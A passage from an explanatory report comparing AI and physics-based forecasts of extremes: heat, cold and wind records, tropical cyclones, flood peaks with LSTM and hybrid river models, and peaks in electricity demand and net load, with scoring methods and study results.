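When the outcome is 3, the root-mean-square error is 0.72 for X and 0.55 for the stretched version, although X has the lower error over all cases. Both forecasts fall further short as the outcome gets more extreme, X nearly twice as fast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that growing underprediction does not prove there is a ceiling, because even an ideal forecast of the mean would show it. The rate of growth would be more informative. With a hard cap, the shortfall would grow by one degree for every extra degree of heat, whereas X's shortfall in this example grows by only 0.2.

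Averaging is probably not the whole explanation. It should matter least at short range, when there is little uncertainty to average over, but Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap there.

### Misses and false alarms

In one of the replies, Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, repeated the comparison for 2022 with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a newer AI model. All the models, including HRES, started from ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the current weather, and were checked against it. On observed records alone, HRES again generally had the lowest squared error. On Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best.

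The table shows why, combining all lead times from one to ten days.

| Record | Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Forecast records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
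| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were right and 99 were false alarms. Aurora forecast 38, of which 27 were right. Aurora also missed more cold records than HRES (65% compared with 49%), but a smaller share of the cold records it forecast were false alarms (22% compared with 46%).

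Which heat forecast is better depends on the user's cost-loss ratio, C/L. In the cost-loss model, relying on HRES costs 152C + 47L per 100 heat records, and relying on Aurora costs 38C + 73L. HRES is cheaper if C/L is below about 0.23, which includes all the real cost-loss ratios Richardson collected. Taggart's score penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, so its ranking does not suit users with ratios this low.

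GraphCast and Pangu-Weather missed more wind records than HRES did, and a larger share of the records they forecast were false alarms. By the same calculation, every user who could gain from any of the three would have lower costs with HRES.

### Comparing the information in each forecast

Users can correct for a model's known biases. If a model tends to forecast 38°C before days that reach 40°C, they can treat a forecast of 38°C as a warning of 40°C. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that evaluates every model after such a correction.

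Their method, *isotonic distributional regression*, takes all of a model's past forecasts and outcomes at one place and lead time. It replaces each single-number forecast with a predictive distribution, choosing the distributions that give the lowest possible average CRPS. The only restriction is that a higher forecast can't lead to a lower distribution. This average is the *potential CRPS*.

Suppose a model forecasts 28, 30, 31 and 33°C on four days, and the actual temperatures are 29, 34, 31 and 36°C. The second and fourth outcomes exceed 32°C. The probability of exceeding 32°C must not fall as the forecast rises, so the method averages the middle two days and assigns probabilities of 0, ½, ½ and 1. Doing the same at every threshold gives the full distributions. If every forecast had been three degrees lower, the result would be identical, because only the order of the forecasts matters.

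Gneiting and colleagues simulated four forecasters who had the same information but reported different things, such as the mean, the median or the 0.9 quantile. Their root-mean-square errors ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, while the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all four.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* applies a threshold-weighted score to forecasts for 2020. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall at every lead time. The results were closer in Biegert and colleagues' comparison for 2022. HRES did best at short lead times, but Aurora had the best score for heat records ten days ahead, and both Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold records at medium to long range. They also split the threshold-weighted squared error into information and miscalibration. The models' forecasts contained roughly similar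 information about records, and most of the differences in that score came from miscalibration.

The scores are only "potential" because the method fits its correction to the same outcomes that it then scores. In a stricter test, *Towards Fair Comparisons* fitted the correction to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds. The fitted distributions also contain only values that have already occurred, so a correction learned from the past gives no probability to any higher value. A forecaster would still need a tail model to turn a good ranking of days into the probability of a new record.

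### Comparing ensembles

Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the problem of comparing an average with a single simulation. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble over land in 2022. The AI ensembles were WeatherGen, the operational version of the diffusion model GenCast, and WeatherNext 2, a newer Google DeepMind model trained on the CRPS. The researchers also tested the IFS ensemble after post-processing with a normal distribution, and they used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth.

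The table's first two result columns are for heat records forecast 72 hours ahead. The last column gives the range over lead times from 12 to 120 hours.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over IFS | Observed records per forecast record | Records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| IFS, post-processed | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
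| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

WeatherNext 2 therefore gave better probabilities of a record and predicted almost the right number of records. Its excess PIT values were also close to uniform, which is somewhat surprising for a model trained on the CRPS.

The last column has the most striking results, but it is the weakest evidence. It includes only records that happened, so a forecaster could improve these results by making every ensemble wider. The post-processed IFS forecasts did as well on it as WeatherNext 2, even though they predicted nearly 40% too many records.

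On record days, HRES was above the IFS ensemble average more than 80% of the time. HRES's good results on observed records in the first study therefore don't imply that the physics-based ensemble gives good probabilities of a record. Either AI ensemble would have given forecasters better probabilities.

One weakness of this test is that the records date from 1979 to 2017, while the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the "records" may therefore have been below values in its training data.

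### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021. They compared the IFS ensemble's forecasts for 2022 with those of four AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini (a reduced version of GenCast). They also raised the threshold beyond the record, in steps based on how much each month's highest temperature varies from year to year. If a town's July record is 38°C and its highest July temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5°C, the highest threshold is two standard deviations above the record, or 41°C.

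Two days ahead, all four AI models improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by 18% to 34% at the heat record and by 55% to 62% at the most extreme heat threshold. For cold, the improvement was 34% to 41% at the record and 20% to 42% at the most extreme threshold. All these improvements shrank with lead time, and ten days ahead the improvement at the heat record was only 2% to 10%.

The results for wind were less consistent. Two days ahead, three of the models scored 16% to 19% better than the IFS ensemble on wind records, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were each about 5% worse at the most extreme threshold, and only ArchesWeatherGen kept an advantage throughout.

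A model can improve its score by giving more probability to records that happen or less to records that don't. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the heat-record threshold came from cases where no record occurred, compared with 54% to 58% for the other three models. Avoiding false alarms is useful, since every unnecessary warning costs money, but it doesn't mean that the model predicts actual records better.

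The heat results at the most extreme threshold need even more caution. Only 28 cases exceeded it, counting each grid point and time separately, and many of them may belong to the same few heatwaves. Three of the four AI models scored worse than the IFS ensemble on those cases. They scored better overall because of the remaining cases, since the IFS ensemble predicted about eight times as many exceedances as occurred. Lerch and colleagues found that forecasts with lighter tails tend to score better on samples with very few exceedances.

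The cold results are better evidence of skill on actual extremes. About 200 cases exceeded the deepest cold threshold, and all four AI models scored better on them than the IFS ensemble. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS in those cases was 0.38 K, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74 K.

### Which data count as the truth?

For the same year, the IFS ensemble predicted too few heat records in one of these studies and far too many extreme heat records in the other. The studies used different thresholds, grids and reference data. For reference data, Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, and Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5.

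Both data sets are estimates that combine observations with a version of ECMWF's forecast model. ERA5 uses an older version with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, and the operational analysis uses a newer one at about 9 kilometres. The two often differ on extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases were records in both.

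Part of the disagreement arises because the old records come from ERA5 in both cases. The operational analysis has a finer grid that represents mountains and coasts differently, so a place can appear to break a record only because the data set has changed. Wind is especially sensitive to this change. For 2020, Zhang and colleagues found 53,345 wind records in ERA5 and 338,235 in the operational analysis. Biegert and colleagues also compared the operational analysis with ERA5 records, so the change of data set may account for some of the wind records that the AI models missed.

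AI models also tend to reproduce the data they were trained on, so changing the dataset used to score forecasts can reverse the ranking. All four AI ensembles tested by Van Velthoven and colleagues had a better overall CRPS for temperature than the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5. Against the operational analysis, the three trained only on ERA5 were 43% to 61% worse than the IFS ensemble two days ahead, while WeatherNext 2, which was also trained on the operational analysis, was 31% better. In tests by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, when scored against ERA5, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lost much of their advantage on heat records and had worse Brier scores than the IFS ensemble 72 hours ahead.

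The choice of reference data also mattered in the original dispute. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analysis, which is common practice because it doesn't penalise a model for small differences between the two datasets. They also compared operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES using only ECMWF's analysis, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues then tried different combinations of reference data for the 2020 forecasts. For the same ERA5 heat and cold records, two days ahead, all three AI models had lower errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest error when all were scored against the analysis. For observed wind records, HRES had lower errors under every combination. The original finding therefore depends on the reference data for temperature and is more robust for wind, although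 the wind result applies only to records that occurred.

Wessel and colleagues checked the ensembles against 5,778 weather stations, using each station's own records. WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. About half of the station records were above every member of WeatherNext 2's ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS ensemble. The stations are not a fully independent check, because both reference data sets use their observations. But neither AI model had trained on those observations directly, so these smaller improvements are probably a better guide to the AI models' real advantage than the 24% above.

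In the post-processing study described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's raw forecasts implied only 37% of the heat records observed in 2022, whereas here they implied about 103%. Different references might also explain this conflict, but Wang and colleagues used daily maximum temperatures instead of temperatures at fixed hours, so the cause is uncertain.

### Local records and unseen storms

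A temperature can be a record in one place and ordinary in another. On 19 July 2022, London, Paris and Brussels all exceeded their 1979–2017 July records. In forecasts made 36 and 12 hours before the peak in London, every member of the IFS ensemble was too cool, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. Their training data contained many temperatures this high, though not in London. A global model applies the same network everywhere, so it may be able to transfer what it learned in hotter places. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case, the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well.

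Tests on local records therefore can't distinguish transfer between regions from true extrapolation. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, separated the two by removing storms from the training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and others lacked them only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested all versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

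All versions were about equally accurate for global weather. But the version trained without any strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. The versions whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean did better, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the model can learn from strong storms in one region and forecast them in another.

This is the best evidence that AI models can fail to extrapolate. The versions differed only in their training data, so neither squared error nor the choice of reference data can explain their different results. The test was also severe, because its storms had winds at least 44% stronger than any in the reduced training data (Category 2 ends at sustained winds of 95 knots and Category 5 begins at 137). Most new temperature records exceed old ones by far less, relative to the usual variation. FourCastNet is also deterministic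 and several years old, so repeating the experiment with a current ensemble model would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, which is a practical remedy in the meantime.

### Cyclone position and strength

Current AI ensembles predict cyclones' paths very well, but often not their strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, and the operational version of GenCast on tropical cyclones from 2025. They measured how much probability density each ensemble gave to a storm's observed position. FGN beat the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, and GenCast beat it for 78%.

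Both AI models underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI models' winds and pressures resembled those in ERA5, which makes cyclones too weak, even though both models had also trained on the operational analysis. The relationship between wind and pressure was realistic, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the analysis. The test included only cyclones that occurred, so it can't measure how often the models predicted storms that never formed. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite another benchmark in which a US physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested.

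Coarse training data may help to explain why AI models forecast cyclone tracks well but make the winds too weak. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that AI models forecast large-scale weather so well partly because their training data leave out small, fast motions, whose errors grow quickly. When they ran Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour instead of 24, its useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0 days. A cyclone's track depends mostly on large-scale winds, but its strongest winds are in a narrow ring around the eye, which a coarse grid blurs.

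Results from the Atlantic show that AI forecasts of hurricane intensity need not be poor. The US National Hurricane Center reports that its intensity errors in 2025 were larger than the five-year average, partly because many storms strengthened rapidly. Google DeepMind's hurricane model beat the official intensity forecasts at most lead times that season, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). By September 2026, its intensity forecasts for the new season were about as accurate as the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple climatological baseline.

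## How well are flood peaks forecast?

An engineer designing a levee needs to know the flow that a river exceeds once in 100 years on average, while a flood warning service needs the probability that the river will top its bank this week. Even with 50 years of records, an estimate of the 100-year flow can easily be wrong by a third. River models now predict moderate floods well, but in US tests their typical errors on 100-year peaks were still about 40% to 60%, even though they used observed rain instead of a forecast.

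### The 100-year flood at a site

The official US method is Bulletin 17C, or *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2019). Analysts take the highest flow of each year, convert it to a logarithm and fit a Pearson type III distribution, which has a mean m, a standard deviation s and a skew. The T-year flow Q is then given by

log₁₀ Q = m + K × s,

where K depends on the return period and the skew. Suppose m is 3 (a flow of 1,000 cubic metres a second) and s is 0.25. The 100-year flow is about 3,220 if the skew is −0.4, 3,820 if it is zero and 4,510 if it is 0.4. The skew therefore has much the same role as the shape parameter of a GPD. If it is positive, flows have a power-law tail, and if it is negative, they have an upper limit.

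With fifty years of peaks, the estimated skew has a standard error of about 0.34. Analysts therefore average the site's skew with a regional value based on many gauges, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. For example, a site skew of 0.4 and an equally uncertain regional skew of zero average to 0.2, which gives a 100-year flow of 4,150.

Uncertainty in the skew also widens the interval around the estimate. The 90% interval for the 100-year flow would be roughly 2,950 to 4,940 if the skew were known to be zero, and roughly 2,680 to 5,430 if it had to be estimated from the 50 years of data alone. The previous edition, Bulletin 17B, left this uncertainty out of its intervals.

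Floods from before a river gauge was installed can help estimate flood frequency. Bulletin 17C uses the Expected Moments Algorithm, which accepts historical, geological and botanical evidence as ranges, as ASFPM's *USGS Publishes Bulletin 17C* explains. Suppose town records show that, in the century before the gauge was installed, only one flood rose above a bridge, a level reached at 4,000 cubic metres a second. The peak flow in each of the other 99 years is then entered as a range below 4,000. The algorithm uses the current fit to calculate the average contribution of those unmeasured peaks to the mean, variance and skew, refits the distribution, and repeats until the estimates converge. This works only if people would have recorded every flood above the bridge.

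Analysts can treat unusually small annual peaks in a similar way, as values "below a threshold". Otherwise a few very dry years could change the skew and therefore the estimate of the largest floods.

### Floods in a changing climate

Bulletin 17C does not cover rivers where reservoirs, watershed changes or a shifting climate appreciably alter floods, according to ASDSO's *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency (Bulletin 17C)*. *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) notes that hydrologists have no agreed method for such cases.

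The example shows why they disagree. With 50 years of peaks, the standard error of a fitted trend is nearly 6% per decade, so a real increase of 5% per decade would usually go undetected. Yet after another 50 years, that increase would make every flood 28% larger, and the old 100-year flow would recur about every 35 years. This is a good reason to include a trend, but extrapolating the fitted trend for 50 years would add an uncertainty of a factor of 1.7 in either direction, which is larger than the change itself. Some hydrologists therefore prefer a stationary estimate with a safety margin. The change can also be estimated from climate models, but the result then depends on how well they simulate extreme rain.

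### River models that learn from many basins

For warnings, the most common neural network is the *long short-term memory network*, or LSTM. It typically reads a year of daily weather, one day at a time, and updates a set of internal numbers called cell states. Each cell state c changes according to

c(today) = f × c(yesterday) + i × g,

where g is a signal from today's inputs. The "gates" f and i lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new signal to add. A cell state can therefore store something like the amount of snow on the ground. Hydrologists usually train one LSTM on hundreds of river basins together, with each basin's slope, soil and climate as extra inputs.

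The usual training loss is the squared error divided by the variance of each basin's flow, averaged over basins. This is a version of the *Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency* (NSE), which equals 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. Dividing by the variance stops large or wet rivers from dominating training.

Within a basin, the loss is still ordinary squared error. Missing a flood peak by ten standard deviations adds as much to this loss as 100 days with errors of one standard deviation. But squared error also pulls predictions towards the average outcome, and the same recorded rain can precede quite different peaks because rain gauges miss part of many storms. In one of the ordinary tests by Frame and colleagues, the LSTM's predictions varied 0.82 times as much as the observed flows, and its highest 2% of flows were 18% too low. The effect was smaller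 in a second test period, where the figures were 0.94 and 7%.

### Withholding the large floods

Frame and colleagues tested whether an LSTM could predict floods larger than those it was trained on. Using 498 US basins, they trained it only on years whose highest flow had a return period of five years or less, then tested it on years with larger floods. They compared it with an LSTM constrained to conserve water, the Sacramento model (a traditional model that tracks water in soil stores), and the US National Water Model.

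| Model | Median NSE | Bias in the highest 2% of flows |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
| Water-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −20% |

The LSTM also had the lowest average error on annual peaks, except for floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, where the National Water Model was slightly better. That model had an advantage because its developers did not leave large floods out of its calibration data.

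This was a success for the LSTM, but it doesn't prove that the network can extrapolate to flows beyond any in its training data. The excluded floods were large only relative to other flows in their own basins, and a record flow in a dry basin may be ordinary in a wet one. The same problem affects tests of AI weather models on local heat records.

*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 531 basins. It adds a *hybrid* model, in which a neural network sets the parameters of HBV, a simple model of snow, soil water and groundwater. The LSTM had the best overall NSE (0.75, against 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone). For floods above the 25-year level the three were about equally accurate, and for 100-year floods their errors were close to 60%. In some of the largest events, more water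 flowed out of the basin than was recorded as rain. A model that conserves water can't reproduce such a flood unless melting snow supplies the difference.

### Why an LSTM has a maximum flow

An LSTM's prediction has a ceiling that follows directly from its equations. Each cell state c produces a hidden value h = o × tanh(c), where the gate o is between 0 and 1 and tanh is between −1 and 1. Every h is therefore between −1 and 1. The final layer multiplies these values by fixed weights w and adds a constant b, so

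prediction = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ < b + Σ |wᵢ|.

With weights of 20, −10 and 5 and a constant of 2, for example, no amount of rain could produce a prediction above 37.

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) calculated this ceiling for LSTMs trained on Swiss rivers alone or on Swiss and US rivers together. They also recorded the highest flow each network produced when given extreme rain. Flows are given in millimetres a day, the depth a day's flow would reach if spread evenly over the basin.

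| Hidden values | Training rivers | Highest flow in training | Ceiling | Highest flow produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

None of the networks could reproduce the largest flood in its own training data. Flows above the first network's ceiling of 73 occurred on 66 days, about 0.01% of the Swiss training data, so learning them would have reduced the training loss only slightly.

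The first network's output never rose above 60, even with 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days. Baste and colleagues found that during one-day storms, the gates kept much of the extra rain from entering the cell states, many of which were not close to their limits.

They also replaced real storms in 25 catchments with design storms with return periods of 50 to 300 years. In the three catchments with the strongest response, rain increased by 39% between the 50-year and 300-year storms. The LSTM's predicted peak increased by 6% and a hybrid model's by 51%. Hydrologists usually expect a larger share of the rain to run off in larger storms because the ground becomes saturated, so the hybrid's response is more plausible. But there are no observations of these floods to check the predictions against, and on the original storms the LSTM had a slightly lower error than the hybrid (1.08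 against 1.22 millimetres a day).

### Can a different loss or more physics help?

Baste and colleagues also tried a loss that gave extra weight to the largest squared error. The ceiling rose from 73 to 110, but the predicted peaks in the same three catchments rose only from 48 to 53, 43 to 44 and 60 to 63. Raising the ceiling therefore does little to raise the predicted peaks if the network doesn't respond to more rain.

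*Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) further trains models that generate random samples, using a penalty based on expected shortfall (CVaR). One test used daily flows at 64 small gauges in the Ohio River basin. At three of them, with estimated shape parameters from 0.55 to 0.82, the extra training reduced the overall error of all seven models. These models approximate a river's long-run distribution of flows, so the method is more relevant to design than to flood warnings.

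The evidence for hybrid models is stronger, though not consistent across studies. In *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events*, Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026) found that an improved hybrid beat an LSTM on floods at or above the five-year level. The hybrid had lower peak errors in 80% of events at or above the 50-year level. The choice of loss also affected the hybrid more than the LSTM.

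*Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) describes an hourly hybrid model and tests it at 2,831 US gauges. A flood counted as captured if the predicted peak was within 20% of the observed peak and within three hours of it. Among floods at or above the 50-year level, the hybrid captured 33% more than the National Water Model and 159% more than an operational LSTM system.

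Yang and colleagues compared the hybrid with a stronger hourly LSTM on a smaller set of basins. The LSTM had a slightly higher overall NSE (0.726 against 0.710), but its typical error on floods above the 100-year level was 59%, compared with about 39% for the hybrid. The two models used different rainfall data, which may explain part of the gap. When they removed the part of the hybrid that lets intense rain run off before it can soak into the ground, the overall NSE barely changed, from 0.710 to 0.706, but peak errors rose at every return period.

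The peak errors and capture counts in these studies cover only floods that occurred, so they are subject to the forecaster's dilemma. The same research group led both studies that favour the hybrid, so an independent comparison with identical rainfall data and a count of false alarms would be useful.

### Google's global system

Google runs the best-known operational LSTM. Nearing, Cohen and Dube (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, reported that it predicted five-year floods in rivers without gauges at least as accurately as existing methods predicted one-year floods. The model was already providing free forecasts in more than 80 countries. According to PreventionWeb's *AI could help predict floods where traditional methods struggle*, it was trained on data from 5,680 gauges, and its forecasts five days ahead were at least as reliable as same-day estimates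 from GloFAS, the leading global system.

That was a large improvement for places with no local forecasts. But five-year floods are fairly common, so we can learn little from the result about the floods that overtop major levees. The study also allowed a timing error of two days. Yang and colleagues contrast this with their own limit of three hours. An error of two days may be acceptable on a large, slow river, but it makes a flash flood forecast useless.

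A later test suggests that this family of models also responds too weakly to extreme rain. *HydroTuring* (2026) ran publicly released weights from the same family on artificial weather for an average catchment. Predicted runoff was normally 34% of the rain. When the test added storms up to ten times the largest on record, predicted runoff rose by only 35 mm for 526 mm of extra rain, or 7%. This agrees with the Swiss results, although tests on artificial weather are a weak guide to how the operational system would perform on a particular river.

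### Probabilities of high flows

A warning service with a low cost-loss ratio needs a probability as well as a predicted peak. Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation with Deep Learning for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, compared several ways to obtain that probability, including *mixture density networks*. These networks output the centres and widths of several simple distributions, along with the weights used to add them into a full predictive distribution. Modellers can train them with the log score.

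A mixture removes the hard ceiling, but the tail then depends on the type of distribution. Suppose the centre of a network's forecast is stuck at 60 millimetres a day and the river reaches 183. The chance of a flow at least that high is one in 7,300 under a Laplace distribution with a scale of 15, but one in 300 million under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The centre and width of either distribution depend on the same bounded hidden values, so once these stop responding to rain, more rain no longer raises the forecast probability of such a flow.

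Some newer models generate an ensemble of possible flows. *HydroDiffusion* (2025) tested one on the highest 10% of flows in 531 US watersheds. The model's probabilities were more reliable than climatology up to about 0.6 but not above that. Errors above 0.6 matter little to a user who acts once the probability reaches 0.1. Flows this high occur about 36 days a year, so the test is weak evidence of how well the model forecasts floods.

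Another model maps flood depth. *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) estimated the chance of water deeper than 15 centimetres from 20 ensemble members. The probabilities were close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, except in a band a few grid cells wide at the flood's edge. The ensemble's spread was too small for its errors, so a mapped probability of 90% doesn't mean that flooding would occur nine times in ten.

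Existing data could support a stricter check. The basins that Frame and colleagues studied had 84 annual peaks above the 100-year level between 1996 and 2014, compared with only four such floods in Pasche and Engelke's test on the Aare. If the 84 peaks were independent, they would be enough to check a model's average probability for such floods to within about 11%. If a typical storm flooded five of the basins at once, the margin would be about 24%, still small enough to detect a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two.

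## How are electricity demand peaks forecast?

A grid operator needs the distribution of the coming season's highest hourly demand to decide how much generating capacity to keep. It also needs the distribution of tomorrow's *net load*, which is demand minus wind and solar output, to decide how much reserve to hold. Extreme value methods described the tail of net load well in tests on British data. Seasonal forecasts have a weaker record. In Texas in February 2021, demand and power station failures both exceeded the official extreme scenario, the failures by much more.

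### The highest evening of a winter

In the earlier example, winter evening peaks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 41 GW and a standard deviation of 3 GW, so demand exceeds the 50 GW capacity on 0.13% of evenings. If n independent values each stay below a level x with probability F(x), the highest stays below x with probability F(x)ⁿ. Over a winter of 150 evenings, the chance of at least one peak above 50 GW is therefore 1 − 0.99865¹⁵⁰, or 18%.

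In practice, demand on successive evenings isn't independent, because cold weather lasts for days. The last column of the table shows an extreme case in which demand stays the same for five evenings at a time, so a winter has only 30 independent values.

| | Independent evenings | Five-evening spells |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the winter's highest peak | 48.8 GW | 47.0 GW |
| 0.9 quantile of the winter's highest peak | 50.6 GW | 49.1 GW |
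| Chance of any evening above 50 GW | 18% | 4% |
| Expected evenings above 50 GW | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Dependence makes winters with a shortage rarer, but each shortage lasts five evenings instead of one. Planners therefore can't work out the distribution of the winter's peak from the distributions for each evening alone, even if all of them are correct. *Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema* (Yu and Tang, 2025) describes the usual solution, in which planners feed many simulated years of weather into a model of demand, take the highest value from each year and fit an extreme value distribution to the results.

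### Planning measures

North American planners commonly produce two forecasts of a season's peak demand. The actual peak has a 50% chance of exceeding the *50/50 forecast* and a 10% chance of exceeding the *90/10 forecast*. These definitions come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability standards. The two forecasts are the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles of the season's maximum, shown in the first two rows of the table.

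Under the traditional *loss-of-load standard*, demand should exceed available supply on no more than one day in ten years on average. That is a chance of about one in 3,650 per day, much further into the tail than a typical forecast goes. If only winter evenings carry risk and power stations never fail, meeting the standard in the example takes 50.6 GW of capacity, whether or not evenings are independent. Building for the 90/10 peak gives the same capacity when evenings are independent, but only 49.1 GW with five-evening spells, which would mean about five days of shortage per decade.

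Because power stations can fail, the standard depends on the joint distribution of demand and supply, while the 90/10 forecast covers only demand. Neither accounts for the size of a shortage, but *expected unserved energy* does. It is the average amount of electricity that customers want but the system can't deliver, and Yu and Tang note that Australia uses it to set its reliability requirement.

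### What the competitions scored

Forecasting competitions have produced good models of hourly demand but little evidence about extreme peaks. The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2017 attracted more than 300 entrants, according to its organisers (Hong, Xie and Black, 2019, *Global energy forecasting competition 2017*). Entrants had to forecast quantiles of demand for every hour of a future month in eight New England zones and two combined zones (Roach, 2019, *Reconciled boosted models for GEFCom2017 hierarchical probabilistic load forecasting*). Each forecast was scored by its average pinball loss over nine quantiles (*Instructions for GEFCom2017 Qualifying Match*, 2016).

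A month has about 720 hours, so the highest one barely affects a score averaged over all of them. Scoring each hour separately also can't test whether a model correctly captures how demand in one hour depends on demand in others. Roach generated forecasts by simulation, and the same approach could give a distribution for the monthly peak if the simulations reproduce that dependence.

In the qualifying match of the 2022 BigDEAL Challenge, 78 teams forecast a US utility's demand for 2007, and one track covered the size of all 365 daily peaks, according to the organiser's *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Qualifying Match Results* (2022). The score for that track was the average percentage error of point forecasts, so the year's highest peak counted no more than any other day's. The teams also received the actual temperatures for 2007, which removed most of the uncertainty that a real forecaster faces.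 *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) describes a successful entry that included distributional forecasts, but this scoring gave no direct credit for them.

### Net load in Great Britain

The best evidence on tails comes from *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (Browell and Fasiolo, 2021). Much of Britain's wind and solar power comes from small sites that the grid operator sees only as lower demand. Browell and Fasiolo modelled the resulting net load every half-hour in 14 regions. They developed their models on data from 2014 to 2017 and kept 2018 for the final test. Adding wind and sunshine forecasts to a model based on temperature and the calendar reduced the pinball loss for central quantiles by 40% overall. The reduction was 10% in London and 60% in the north of Scotland, where wind capacity exceeds peak demand.

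They modelled the tails with the two-step method described earlier, using quantile regression up to the 0.975 quantile in most regions and a GPD beyond it. The GPD's scale varied with wind, sunshine and expected net load, and its shape was constant. Quantile regression alone was miscalibrated below the 0.01 quantile and above the 0.99 quantile in every region. The GPD tails were consistent with calibration whether or not the scale varied, but the varying scale gave narrower intervals.

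These levels matter because reserve costs much less than a blackout. Browell and Fasiolo put the ratio of reserve cost to the value of lost load at 0.01% to 0.25%, lower than the 0.5% in the earlier cost-loss example. They then calculated how much reserve an operator would need to cover the gap between the median forecast and an extreme quantile. The table shows how using the varying GPD changes that amount.

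| Quantile of net load | Compared with a constant GPD | Compared with past forecast errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9975 | −0.8% | −19.8% |
| 0.999 | −3.2% | −22.1% |
| 0.9995 | −5.3% | −22.9% |
| 0.9999 | −10.8% | −25.8% |

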